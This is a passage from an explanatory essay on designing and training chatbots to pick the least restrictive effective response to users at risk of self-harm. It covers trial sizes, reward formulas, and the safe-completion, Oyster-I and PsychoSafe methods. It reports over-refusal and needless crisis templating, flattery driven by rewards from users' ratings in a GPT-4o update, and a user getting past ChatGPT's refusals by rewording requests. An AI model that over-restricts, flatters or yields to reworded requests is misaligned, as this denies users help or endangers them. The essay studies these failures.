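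In a chatbot version, users with suicidal thoughts but no plan could first be randomised to get either a crisis line number or help writing a safety plan. Those who had contacted nobody by the next day would be randomised again, to either a second conversation or an offer to set up a trusted contact. This would compare whole ladders, so it could show whether it is better to start low and move up or to start higher, which Dawson and the defenders of stepped care disagree about.

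### How many people a trial would need

Serious outcomes are rare even among people at risk, so trials of them have to be enormous. Suppose 0.5 per cent of users in a trial would normally need hospital treatment for self-harm during the follow-up period, and a better ladder would reduce this to 0.4 per cent. That is one case in five prevented. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

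*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two rates. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5 per cent, counting differences in either direction, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of this size. With *p₁* = 0.005 and *p₂* = 0.004, the term in square brackets is about 0.00896 and the bottom of the fraction is 0.000001. The result is about 70,000 people per group, or 140,000 in all. The conclusion would depend on a difference of around 70 cases, with 350 in one group and 280 in the other.

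The required sample size is very sensitive to these assumptions. If the new ladder halved the rate, about 9,400 people per group would be enough. If only half of the participants reached a point where the two ladders differ, the overall fall would shrink to 0.05 percentage points, and the trial would need almost 300,000 people per group. Researchers should therefore randomise people when they first show signs of risk, not when they open an account. Nearly any trial would be too small to detect an effect on deaths. Detecting a one-fifth fall from 14 deaths per 100,000 people a year, roughly the American suicide rate, would take about 2.5 million people per group.

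Only a handful of companies have enough users for a trial this large. OpenAI estimates that more than a million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in conversations with ChatGPT. Finding out what happened to them afterwards is harder. If researchers lose track of 30 per cent of participants, they have to recruit about 100,000 per group. If people drop out more often under one ladder than the other, the comparison may be biased however many people the researchers recruit.

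### Nearer outcomes

Trials can be much smaller if they measure a more common outcome. A trial would need about 1,100 people per group to detect a rise from 20 to 25 per cent in the share of users who contact another person within a day. Trials could also measure whether users finished a safety plan, put distance between themselves and the means of suicide, or felt less of an urge to die the next morning.

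Early outcomes, such as starting treatment or calling a crisis line, can mislead. In one trial, suicidal adolescents who received motivational interviewing were more likely to start treatment than the comparison group, but their suicidal thoughts didn't improve more. A chatbot could also increase calls to crisis lines by pressing people to call when they didn't need to. Researchers could use early outcomes to discard steps that clearly don't work, then test the few that remain in a large trial using health records.

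The outcome a trial measures also has to fit the kind of self-harming choice. For the climber and the woman planning a fast, a trial could measure whether they knew the danger signs beforehand and whether they suffered a harm they had wanted to avoid, since staying at home or eating isn't necessarily the best result. It should also measure the bad effects of restriction, such as users feeling coerced, leaving for a less careful system or no longer being honest, because otherwise the most intrusive ladder would tend to look best.

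### Randomising people at risk

Medical ethics permits randomly assigning how a chatbot treats someone who may die when experts don't know which option is better. They don't know whether a chatbot should persist after a refusal, so a trial can randomize this. It should not withhold measures that are likely to help. Every group should get crisis contacts and direct questions about safety, and an attempt in progress should always get the strongest response the system has.

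Consent is harder, because a person in crisis is in a bad position to read a study form, and stopping to present one could do harm. Companies could ask users in advance, when they set up an account or choose a trusted contact, and let them leave the trial at any time. The people who agree may be more trusting than those who don't, so the results might not apply to the users who most fear an alert. Asking in advance is still better than enrolling people without their consent.

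A researcher who asks someone the next morning whether he still wants to die must also be ready to act on the answer. Asking seems to be safe. Tommaso Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in 2014, and none found that asking about suicide significantly increased suicidal thoughts. A board with no stake in the company should watch the results as they come in and stop the trial if one group is clearly doing worse.

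A company that changes its chatbot without a trial is still experimenting on its users. When OpenAI released models that abandoned referrals about twice as quickly, the change reached everyone who used them, with no comparison group and no one assigned to count the harm. Testing such a change first on a random half of consenting users would expose fewer people to a mistake and make it possible to detect one.

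## Training a model to choose the least restrictive effective step

Trials could show which steps work, but a model would still have to learn when to take each one. Most safety training teaches only when to refuse. A developer labels requests as harmful or harmless and rewards the model for refusing the harmful ones and helping with the rest.

### Why refuse-or-comply labels cannot teach a ladder

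Binary labels can't distinguish the ladder's eight steps. If the correct label for a suicidal message is "refuse", a one-line rejection earns the same reward as a patient conversation that withholds the dangerous information and ends in a safety plan, so training gives the model no reason to prefer the conversation. Binary labels also don't measure the size of a mistake. Giving a climber one warning too many is a much smaller error than refusing him a weather forecast, but a binary label either leaves out the first error or counts both the same.

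A model trained this way can also learn to answer or refuse based on how a request is worded. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 model twice for the same technical details about igniting a firework material from a distance. It answered in full when the request resembled an engineering exercise and refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious. Sam Nelson got past ChatGPT's refusals in much the same way.

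Developers still use binary rewards. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) rewards a model for refusing malicious requests and penalises it for refusing benign ones. The penalty discourages over-restriction only for requests that someone has already labelled benign, and the request from the woman who wants to fast isn't clearly benign or malicious.

Finer labels aren't enough on their own. In *Risk and Refusal*, models refused less often when they were told how serious a suicidal message was, but their replies were no less risky. A protocol from clinicians, which also included instructions on what to do, significantly reduced the risk in 22 of 24 comparisons. The models received this guidance in prompts rather than through training, but the result suggests that training should connect each level of risk to a response.

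### Safe completion

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with safe completion, which focuses on the content of the reply rather than the request. Yuan and colleagues describe two stages of training.

In the first, a reasoning model receives a request with OpenAI's written safety policy, and the developers record its reasoning and reply. They discard unsafe examples and remove the policy from the rest. A new model then learns to produce the same reasoning and reply from the request alone. It can answer fully, give general guidance without operational detail, or refuse with a reason and alternatives.

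The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Two automatic graders score each reply from 0 to 1, one for safety (*s*) and one for helpfulness (*h*). The reward is

*r = h × s*

Training gives no reward to a severely unsafe reply, however helpful, and little reward to a safe but curt refusal. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as suggesting an alternative that serves the user's wellbeing.

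Multiplying helpfulness by safety favours the middle of the ladder, as some invented scores show. Suppose a complete plan for a very long fast scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, so its reward is 0.3. A flat refusal scores 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A shorter plan with medical checks scores 0.7 and 1, for the highest reward of the three, 0.7. However, a reply that scored 1 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety would get 0.8. OpenAI describes the aim as being as helpful as possible within safety limits, but multiplying the scores allows some safety to be traded for helpfulness.

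To isolate the effect of the method, the researchers trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. The tests used about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use. In the controlled comparison, safe completion made replies safer when the user's intent was unclear and left safety about the same otherwise. When the intent was malicious, safe replies were over a point more helpful on a four-point scale, mostly because the model offered cautions and alternatives instead of a bare refusal.

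People who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy rated replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They judged 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's replies safe, against 87 per cent for the model trained on refusals. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30 per cent. The safe-completion model's unsafe replies were also less harmful. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe replies could have done moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's.

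This is good evidence that a model can learn to give partial help. But the main tests covered crime, erotic content, hate speech and private data, not self-harm. Under the policy on illicit behaviour, a model should disengage when a user clearly states an intention to do harm. When users intend to harm themselves, that statement is the strongest reason to keep talking. The graders also see only the request and the final reply, so they can't reward a question for what the user's answer would reveal.

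In May 2026, OpenAI built on safe completion by training ChatGPT to become more cautious as warning signs accumulate within and across conversations. Its tests measured how often the model gave the intended safe response in high-risk cases. These tests reward escalating at the right time, but a model that never de-escalated could still score well. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more conservative approach, adding explanations and alternatives to refusals without changing which requests the model refuses, so needless refusals would become more pleasant but no less frequent.

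### Constructive safety alignment

Alibaba's *Oyster-I* (2025) is more directly concerned with people who may hurt themselves. It starts from the observation that many risky requests come from distressed or misinformed users, who may go to a less careful source if a model turns them away. Its method, constructive safety alignment, treats a conversation as a game in which the model moves first and the user reacts. The model can't see whether the user is harmless, vulnerable or malicious, so it has to guess. Leaving out computing costs, its payoff is

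*α × retention − β × risk*

where retention is the user's willingness to come back. Alibaba set *α* to 1 and *β* to 2, so that risk counts double.

To produce training examples, a model first writes out its reasoning as separate decisions about what the user wants, what the risk is, which guideline applies and how to respond. A safety grader criticises the draft, and the model may change any part of its strategy. A satisfaction grader then scores the new draft for politeness, willingness to help, completeness, coherence and detail, and the model may change only the parts that don't concern safety. After several rounds, the better drafts become the preferred answers in training pairs.

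In the paper's example, a manufacturer asks what to add to food so that customers keep coming back. The first draft explains how to get people hooked, the second is a refusal, and the third suggests better flavours, contrasting textures and honest sourcing.

Alibaba trained two open models with 14 billion parameters on a dataset of 33,170 examples, of which 1,420 (about 4 per cent) were harmless requests. On a benchmark of 383 requests, human raters gave the version based on Qwen3 a safety score of 0.95, up from 0.83 before training. Its retention score fell from 0.66 to 0.60, but its combined score rose from 0.32 to 0.50, matching GPT-5's.

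It is less clear that the method teaches the middle steps. Alibaba also tested the drafting procedure on unsafe requests with a smaller Qwen model. Partial refusals fell from 15 to 5 per cent of replies, while full refusals rose from 56 to 64 per cent and full compliance from 29 to 31 per cent. Alibaba presents the drop as an improvement because it considers partial refusals ambiguous. Some of these requests may well deserve a full refusal, but it is worrying to teach graduated intervention with a procedure that moves replies towards full refusal and full compliance.

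The payoff is a larger problem because it counts a user's wish to come back, which isn't the same as the user being better off, and because the risk term includes fines and damage to the developer's reputation. One sample reply, to someone who seems to be considering suicide, received full marks even though it didn't ask whether the user was in immediate danger. It was sympathetic, corrected a false belief that death would be painless, and listed a crisis line, an app and a hospital. The paper acknowledges that its benchmark is entirely in Chinese, consists mostly of single messages and has too few cases of suicidal thoughts.

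### PsychoSafe

*PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) bases its idea of a good refusal on counselling methods, including safety planning for suicidal users and motivational interviewing for drug use. Its 8,019 prompts, collected from public safety datasets, include 2,578 about suicide and self-harm and 1,998 about alcohol, tobacco and other drugs. The rest concern weapons, violence and sexual crimes.

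Only 14 handwritten replies served as the correct answers to all these prompts, about one reply for every 570. An expert in psychology reviewed the replies. Each has four parts: a supportive refusal, a short self-help step, a referral and a hopeful closing.

The team tried two ways of getting Qwen 3.5 27B, an open model, to reply like this. One was a long system prompt that explained the approach and encouraged the model to adapt to the user. The other was fine-tuning. For each prompt, a larger model invented reasoning that could have led to the handwritten reply, and Qwen learned to reproduce both the reasoning and the reply. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, was

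*−Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)*

Here *x* is the prompt and *yₜ* is the next word or word fragment of the target text. The loss falls as the model gives higher probability to exactly those words, so a different reply that suited the user better would count as a mistake.

A language model then judged replies to 500 new prompts.

| Version | Refused | Gave outside resources | Relevance (1 to 5) | Overall (0 to 100) |
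|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 90.6% | 64.8% | 3.90 | 71.9 |
| PsychoSafe prompt | 96.0% | 95.2% | 4.52 | 92.0 |
| Fine-tuned, ordinary prompt | 100% | 99.8% | 3.37 | 82.7 |

The fine-tuned model nearly always gave a referral, but it often treated factual or harmless questions as crises and sometimes mistook victims for perpetrators. On a separate test with unsafe requests that closely resemble harmless ones, it refused only 17 per cent, against 59 per cent before fine-tuning. It seems to have learned to apply the template by topic rather than to recognise danger. The PsychoSafe prompt raised refusals of those unsafe requests to 78.5 per cent, but it also raised refusals of the harmless ones from 13 to 24 per cent.

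The scoring also favours restriction, because refusing counts for a quarter of the overall score. A chatbot that answered Nelson's first question by explaining the danger signs could have lost marks for not refusing. Barmina and colleagues say their results show good communication, not better outcomes for users.

Together, the three projects cover much of the lower and middle ladder, but leave the same gaps.

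| Part of the ladder | Safe completion | Oyster-I | PsychoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, with risk information if needed (steps 1 and 2) | Yes | Yes | Mostly left to the original model |
| Ask about aims and circumstances (step 3) | No reward for what the answer reveals | No reward for what the answer reveals | Not part of the template |
| Give a safer version or withhold a detail (steps 4 and 5) | The main aim | An aim, but partial refusals fell in one test | Withholds the requested help |
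| Plan for safety and refer (step 6) | General redirection | Referral | Self-help step and referral |
| Alert someone or call for help (steps 7 and 8) | No | No | No |

### Two rules for choosing a step

None of these projects separates the burden a step places on users from how much they like the reply, which a rule for choosing steps has to do. Suppose a user has shown signs of suicidal intent. Let *p* be the probability that he is at acute risk, *L* the harm if he is and nobody acts, *c* the burden a step places on his freedom, and *e* the share of the risk that the step removes. The expected harm after the step is *pL(1 − e)*.

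A cost rule adds the two burdens together and chooses the step with the lowest total:

*minimise c + pL(1 − e)*

A ceiling rule fixes the most harm anyone may leave in place, *t*, and chooses the least restrictive step that stays within it:

*minimise c subject to pL(1 − e) ≤ t*

The ceiling rule expresses the least restrictive effective step in terms of these quantities. In the invented example below, *L* is 100 and *p* is 0.12.

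| Step | *c* | *e* | Harm still expected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give risk information and a crisis line | 1 | 0.2 | 9.6 | 10.6 |
| Make a safety plan | 2 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Alert a contact chosen in advance | 6 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 9.6 |

The cost rule chooses the safety plan. With a ceiling of 5, the ceiling rule chooses the alert, because the plan leaves an expected harm of 6.

The cost rule switches from one step to the next where their totals are equal. Information and the plan tie when 1 + 80*p* = 2 + 50*p*, so *p* = 1/30. The plan and the alert tie when 2 + 50*p* = 6 + 30*p*, so *p* = 0.2. Under the cost rule, the system therefore alerts the contact only when the probability of acute risk is above one in five.

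The two rules differ on what each user is owed. Among a hundred users like this one, 12 are at acute risk. Alerting every contact instead of making plans would prevent the equivalent of 2.4 more disasters, but 88 people who are not in acute danger would have a relative alerted. On these numbers, the cost rule rejects the alerts. The ceiling rule entitles each person to a certain level of protection, even if the loss of freedom to others outweighs the harm prevented. It would still choose the alert if *c* were 60, so a system that uses it also needs Byskov's proportionality condition.

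The ceiling rule can be less strict than the cost rule. At *p* = 0.05, information alone leaves an expected harm of 4, so the ceiling rule stops there. The cost rule goes on to the safety plan, because the plan adds one unit of cost but removes 1.5 units of harm. When *p* is above 1/6, no step on this list meets the ceiling, so a developer has to add a stronger step or tell the system to use whichever step leaves the least harm.

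It would be a mistake to use either rule unchanged for a considered choice, because if *L* is large enough, both can justify overriding a mountaineer who fully understands the risks. Capacity law avoids this by ruling out forced treatment before any weighing begins, as in Ms C's case. A developer could likewise remove the coercive steps for considered choices and include in *L* only the harms the person would want to avoid. For suicidal intent, a ceiling with a proportionality check is easier to defend, because death can't be undone.

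*Safety Game* (2025) applies a related idea without retraining the model. It scores several candidate replies for helpfulness and for extra risk compared with a safe fallback, then favours helpful replies while keeping the average extra risk within a fixed limit. Because it maximises helpfulness rather than minimising restriction, it can still favour a useful reply that ends with an unnecessary alert.

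### Turning the rules into a training signal

Nobody has trained a model on the whole ladder. The proposals below could be combined, but several have no direct test.

Clinicians could read the same conversation with two endings that are one step apart, such as a safety plan alone and a safety plan with an alert, and rank them. Comparing distant steps, such as giving a weather forecast and calling an ambulance, would teach the model little, because almost everyone would agree on the ranking. The clinicians should say separately which ending would protect the person better and which would interfere more, so that their views on *e* and *c* don't get mixed up. People who have been in the user's position should also judge the interference.

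A reward model can learn from such comparisons by giving each reply a score *r* so that

*P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)))*

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, not the share of risk removed. *Oyster-I* applies this formula to drafts that differ in satisfaction and risk. No published study seems to have applied it to adjacent steps in conversations about self-harm.

Training on paired conversations would teach the model which facts matter. The conversations in each pair would differ in only one detail, such as whether the woman planning a fast says she has become afraid of eating. The model would earn the full reward only if it chose the right step in both. Other pairs would change a detail that shouldn't matter and reward the model for staying on the same step. PsychoSafe showed a weakness on a test of unsafe requests that look harmless, and training on similar pairs might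 help correct it. Paired training is also untested for a ladder.

A penalty for needless restriction should apply to risky conversations as well as harmless ones. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026), which trains models that handle images as well as text, subtracts a penalty when the model refuses a benign request. A person with passive thoughts of death hasn't made a benign request, but calling an ambulance for him could still be a serious mistake. Suppose clinicians would accept any step from *l* to *u*, and the model chooses step *m*. The reward could be

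*−a × max(m − u, 0) − b × max(l − m, 0)*

The weight *a* sets the penalty for doing too much, and *b* sets the penalty for doing too little. As with the ladder measures, their balance should depend on the kind of choice. This version of the penalty is also untested.

The reward should cover the whole conversation, since a good first reply may not lead to a good outcome. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that this is feasible. The researchers trained Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to interview simulated patients, who revealed important facts only if the model built trust and asked the right questions. An automatic grader scored each complete interview and penalised unsafe decisions. The trained model failed to send a patient in acute danger to urgent care in 12.9 per cent of 256 difficult simulated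 cases, down from 30.5 per cent before training.

Psychiatrists also played patients in 120 text consultations. Other psychiatrists, who didn't know which model they were reading, preferred the trained one in 46 of 60 matched pairs. The improvement therefore wasn't limited to simulated patients, although the simulation exaggerated it. The same automatic grader found a gain of 0.34 points with simulated patients and 0.21 with the psychiatrists. None of the study's three main safety measures includes needless referrals to urgent care, so the study shows only that this kind of training can reduce under-intervention.

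Training should also value questions for what their answers reveal, which is worth nothing if no answer could change the chatbot's step. In the invented example, the lowest total without a question is 8. If a question revealed for certain whether the user was at acute risk, the chatbot could alert the contact of everyone at risk and give the others only information. The average total would fall to 5.2, so the question would be worth asking if its burden on the user was less than 2.8. Real answers are less reliable. If 60 per cent of people at risk said so and 5 per cent of the others gave an alarming answer by mistake, the question would be worth only about 1.

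Nobody has tested a reward that values each question by how much it improves the choice of step. Existing rewards only approximate this. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* found that a bonus for short conversations, borrowed from earlier work, discouraged questions where they were needed. The paper kept the bonus but made it small. Training can also make conversations too long. With psychiatrists playing the patients, Schmidgall and colleagues' model took a median of 60 turns, compared with 8 before training. That may suit a psychiatric intake, but someone in a crisis would probably leave long before the end.

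Humans should make the final decision on some steps. The model could learn to recommend an alert and let human reviewers decide whether to send it, as in OpenAI's Trusted Contact. The reviewers could stop a false alarm, but they wouldn't see cases where the model failed to ask a question or recommend an alert. Schmidgall and colleagues make the same point about software filters, which can block a dangerous sentence but can't add one that the model left out.

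### What could go wrong

The least certain number in either rule is *e*, because nobody knows how much each step reduces harm in a chatbot conversation. Small errors in *e* can change the answer a lot. If an alert removes 60 per cent of the risk instead of 70, the cost rule's threshold for alerting a contact rises from *p* = 0.2 to 0.4. Until trials measure these effects, clinicians have to guess them, and a model trained on their guesses will repeat them with too much confidence.

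The clinicians may be judging different things. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, interviewed the three psychiatrists whose ratings of chatbot replies had agreed poorly. One looked first for anything that could hurt someone, and gave the highest marks because most replies passed. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make the user close the chat. The third wanted attention to culture and an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI.

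The third psychiatrist gave 92 per cent of the replies 2 out of 5 for how well they made the chatbot's limits clear, including nearly all the replies the first psychiatrist had given 4. A reward model trained on the average of their scores would match neither psychiatrist's judgment. A developer could instead train the model to predict each clinician's judgment separately, then decide openly how to combine the predictions. The clinicians would still disagree, but it would be clear whose view the model had learned.

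Users' approval is an even less reliable guide. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering, and later said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem. Nelson would probably have approved of many of the answers that put him in danger. Approval is useful evidence of how intrusive a step feels, so it belongs in the estimate of *c*, but it shouldn't count as evidence that the step worked.

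Liability pushes the company the other way, toward more alerts. A needless alert mostly harms the user, while the company may have to pay for a death. Suppose the company counts only a tenth of *c* but all of the remaining harm. In the invented example, the cost rule then alerts the contact when *p* exceeds 0.02 instead of 0.2. When *p* is 0.02, 98 of every 100 alerts would concern someone who wasn't at acute risk. The company could cause this by changing one weight in the reward, even if the graders were unbiased. Publishing the weights, or letting an outside body set them, would make the change much harder to hide.

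The cases that matter most are rare, so developers have to add many more severe cases to the training data, which can teach the model that danger is common. Suppose half of the training conversations involve acute risk, but only 1 per cent of real ones do. When the model estimates a 50 per cent risk from a message, the real risk is then about 1 per cent. Developers can correct for this by adjusting the model's estimates to match real use, if they know how common acute risk is among the people who write such messages. Simulated patients can supply more of the severe cases, but people who hide a crisis are hard to simulate well. They are also the users whom the model trained by Schmidgall and colleagues most often failed to send to urgent care.
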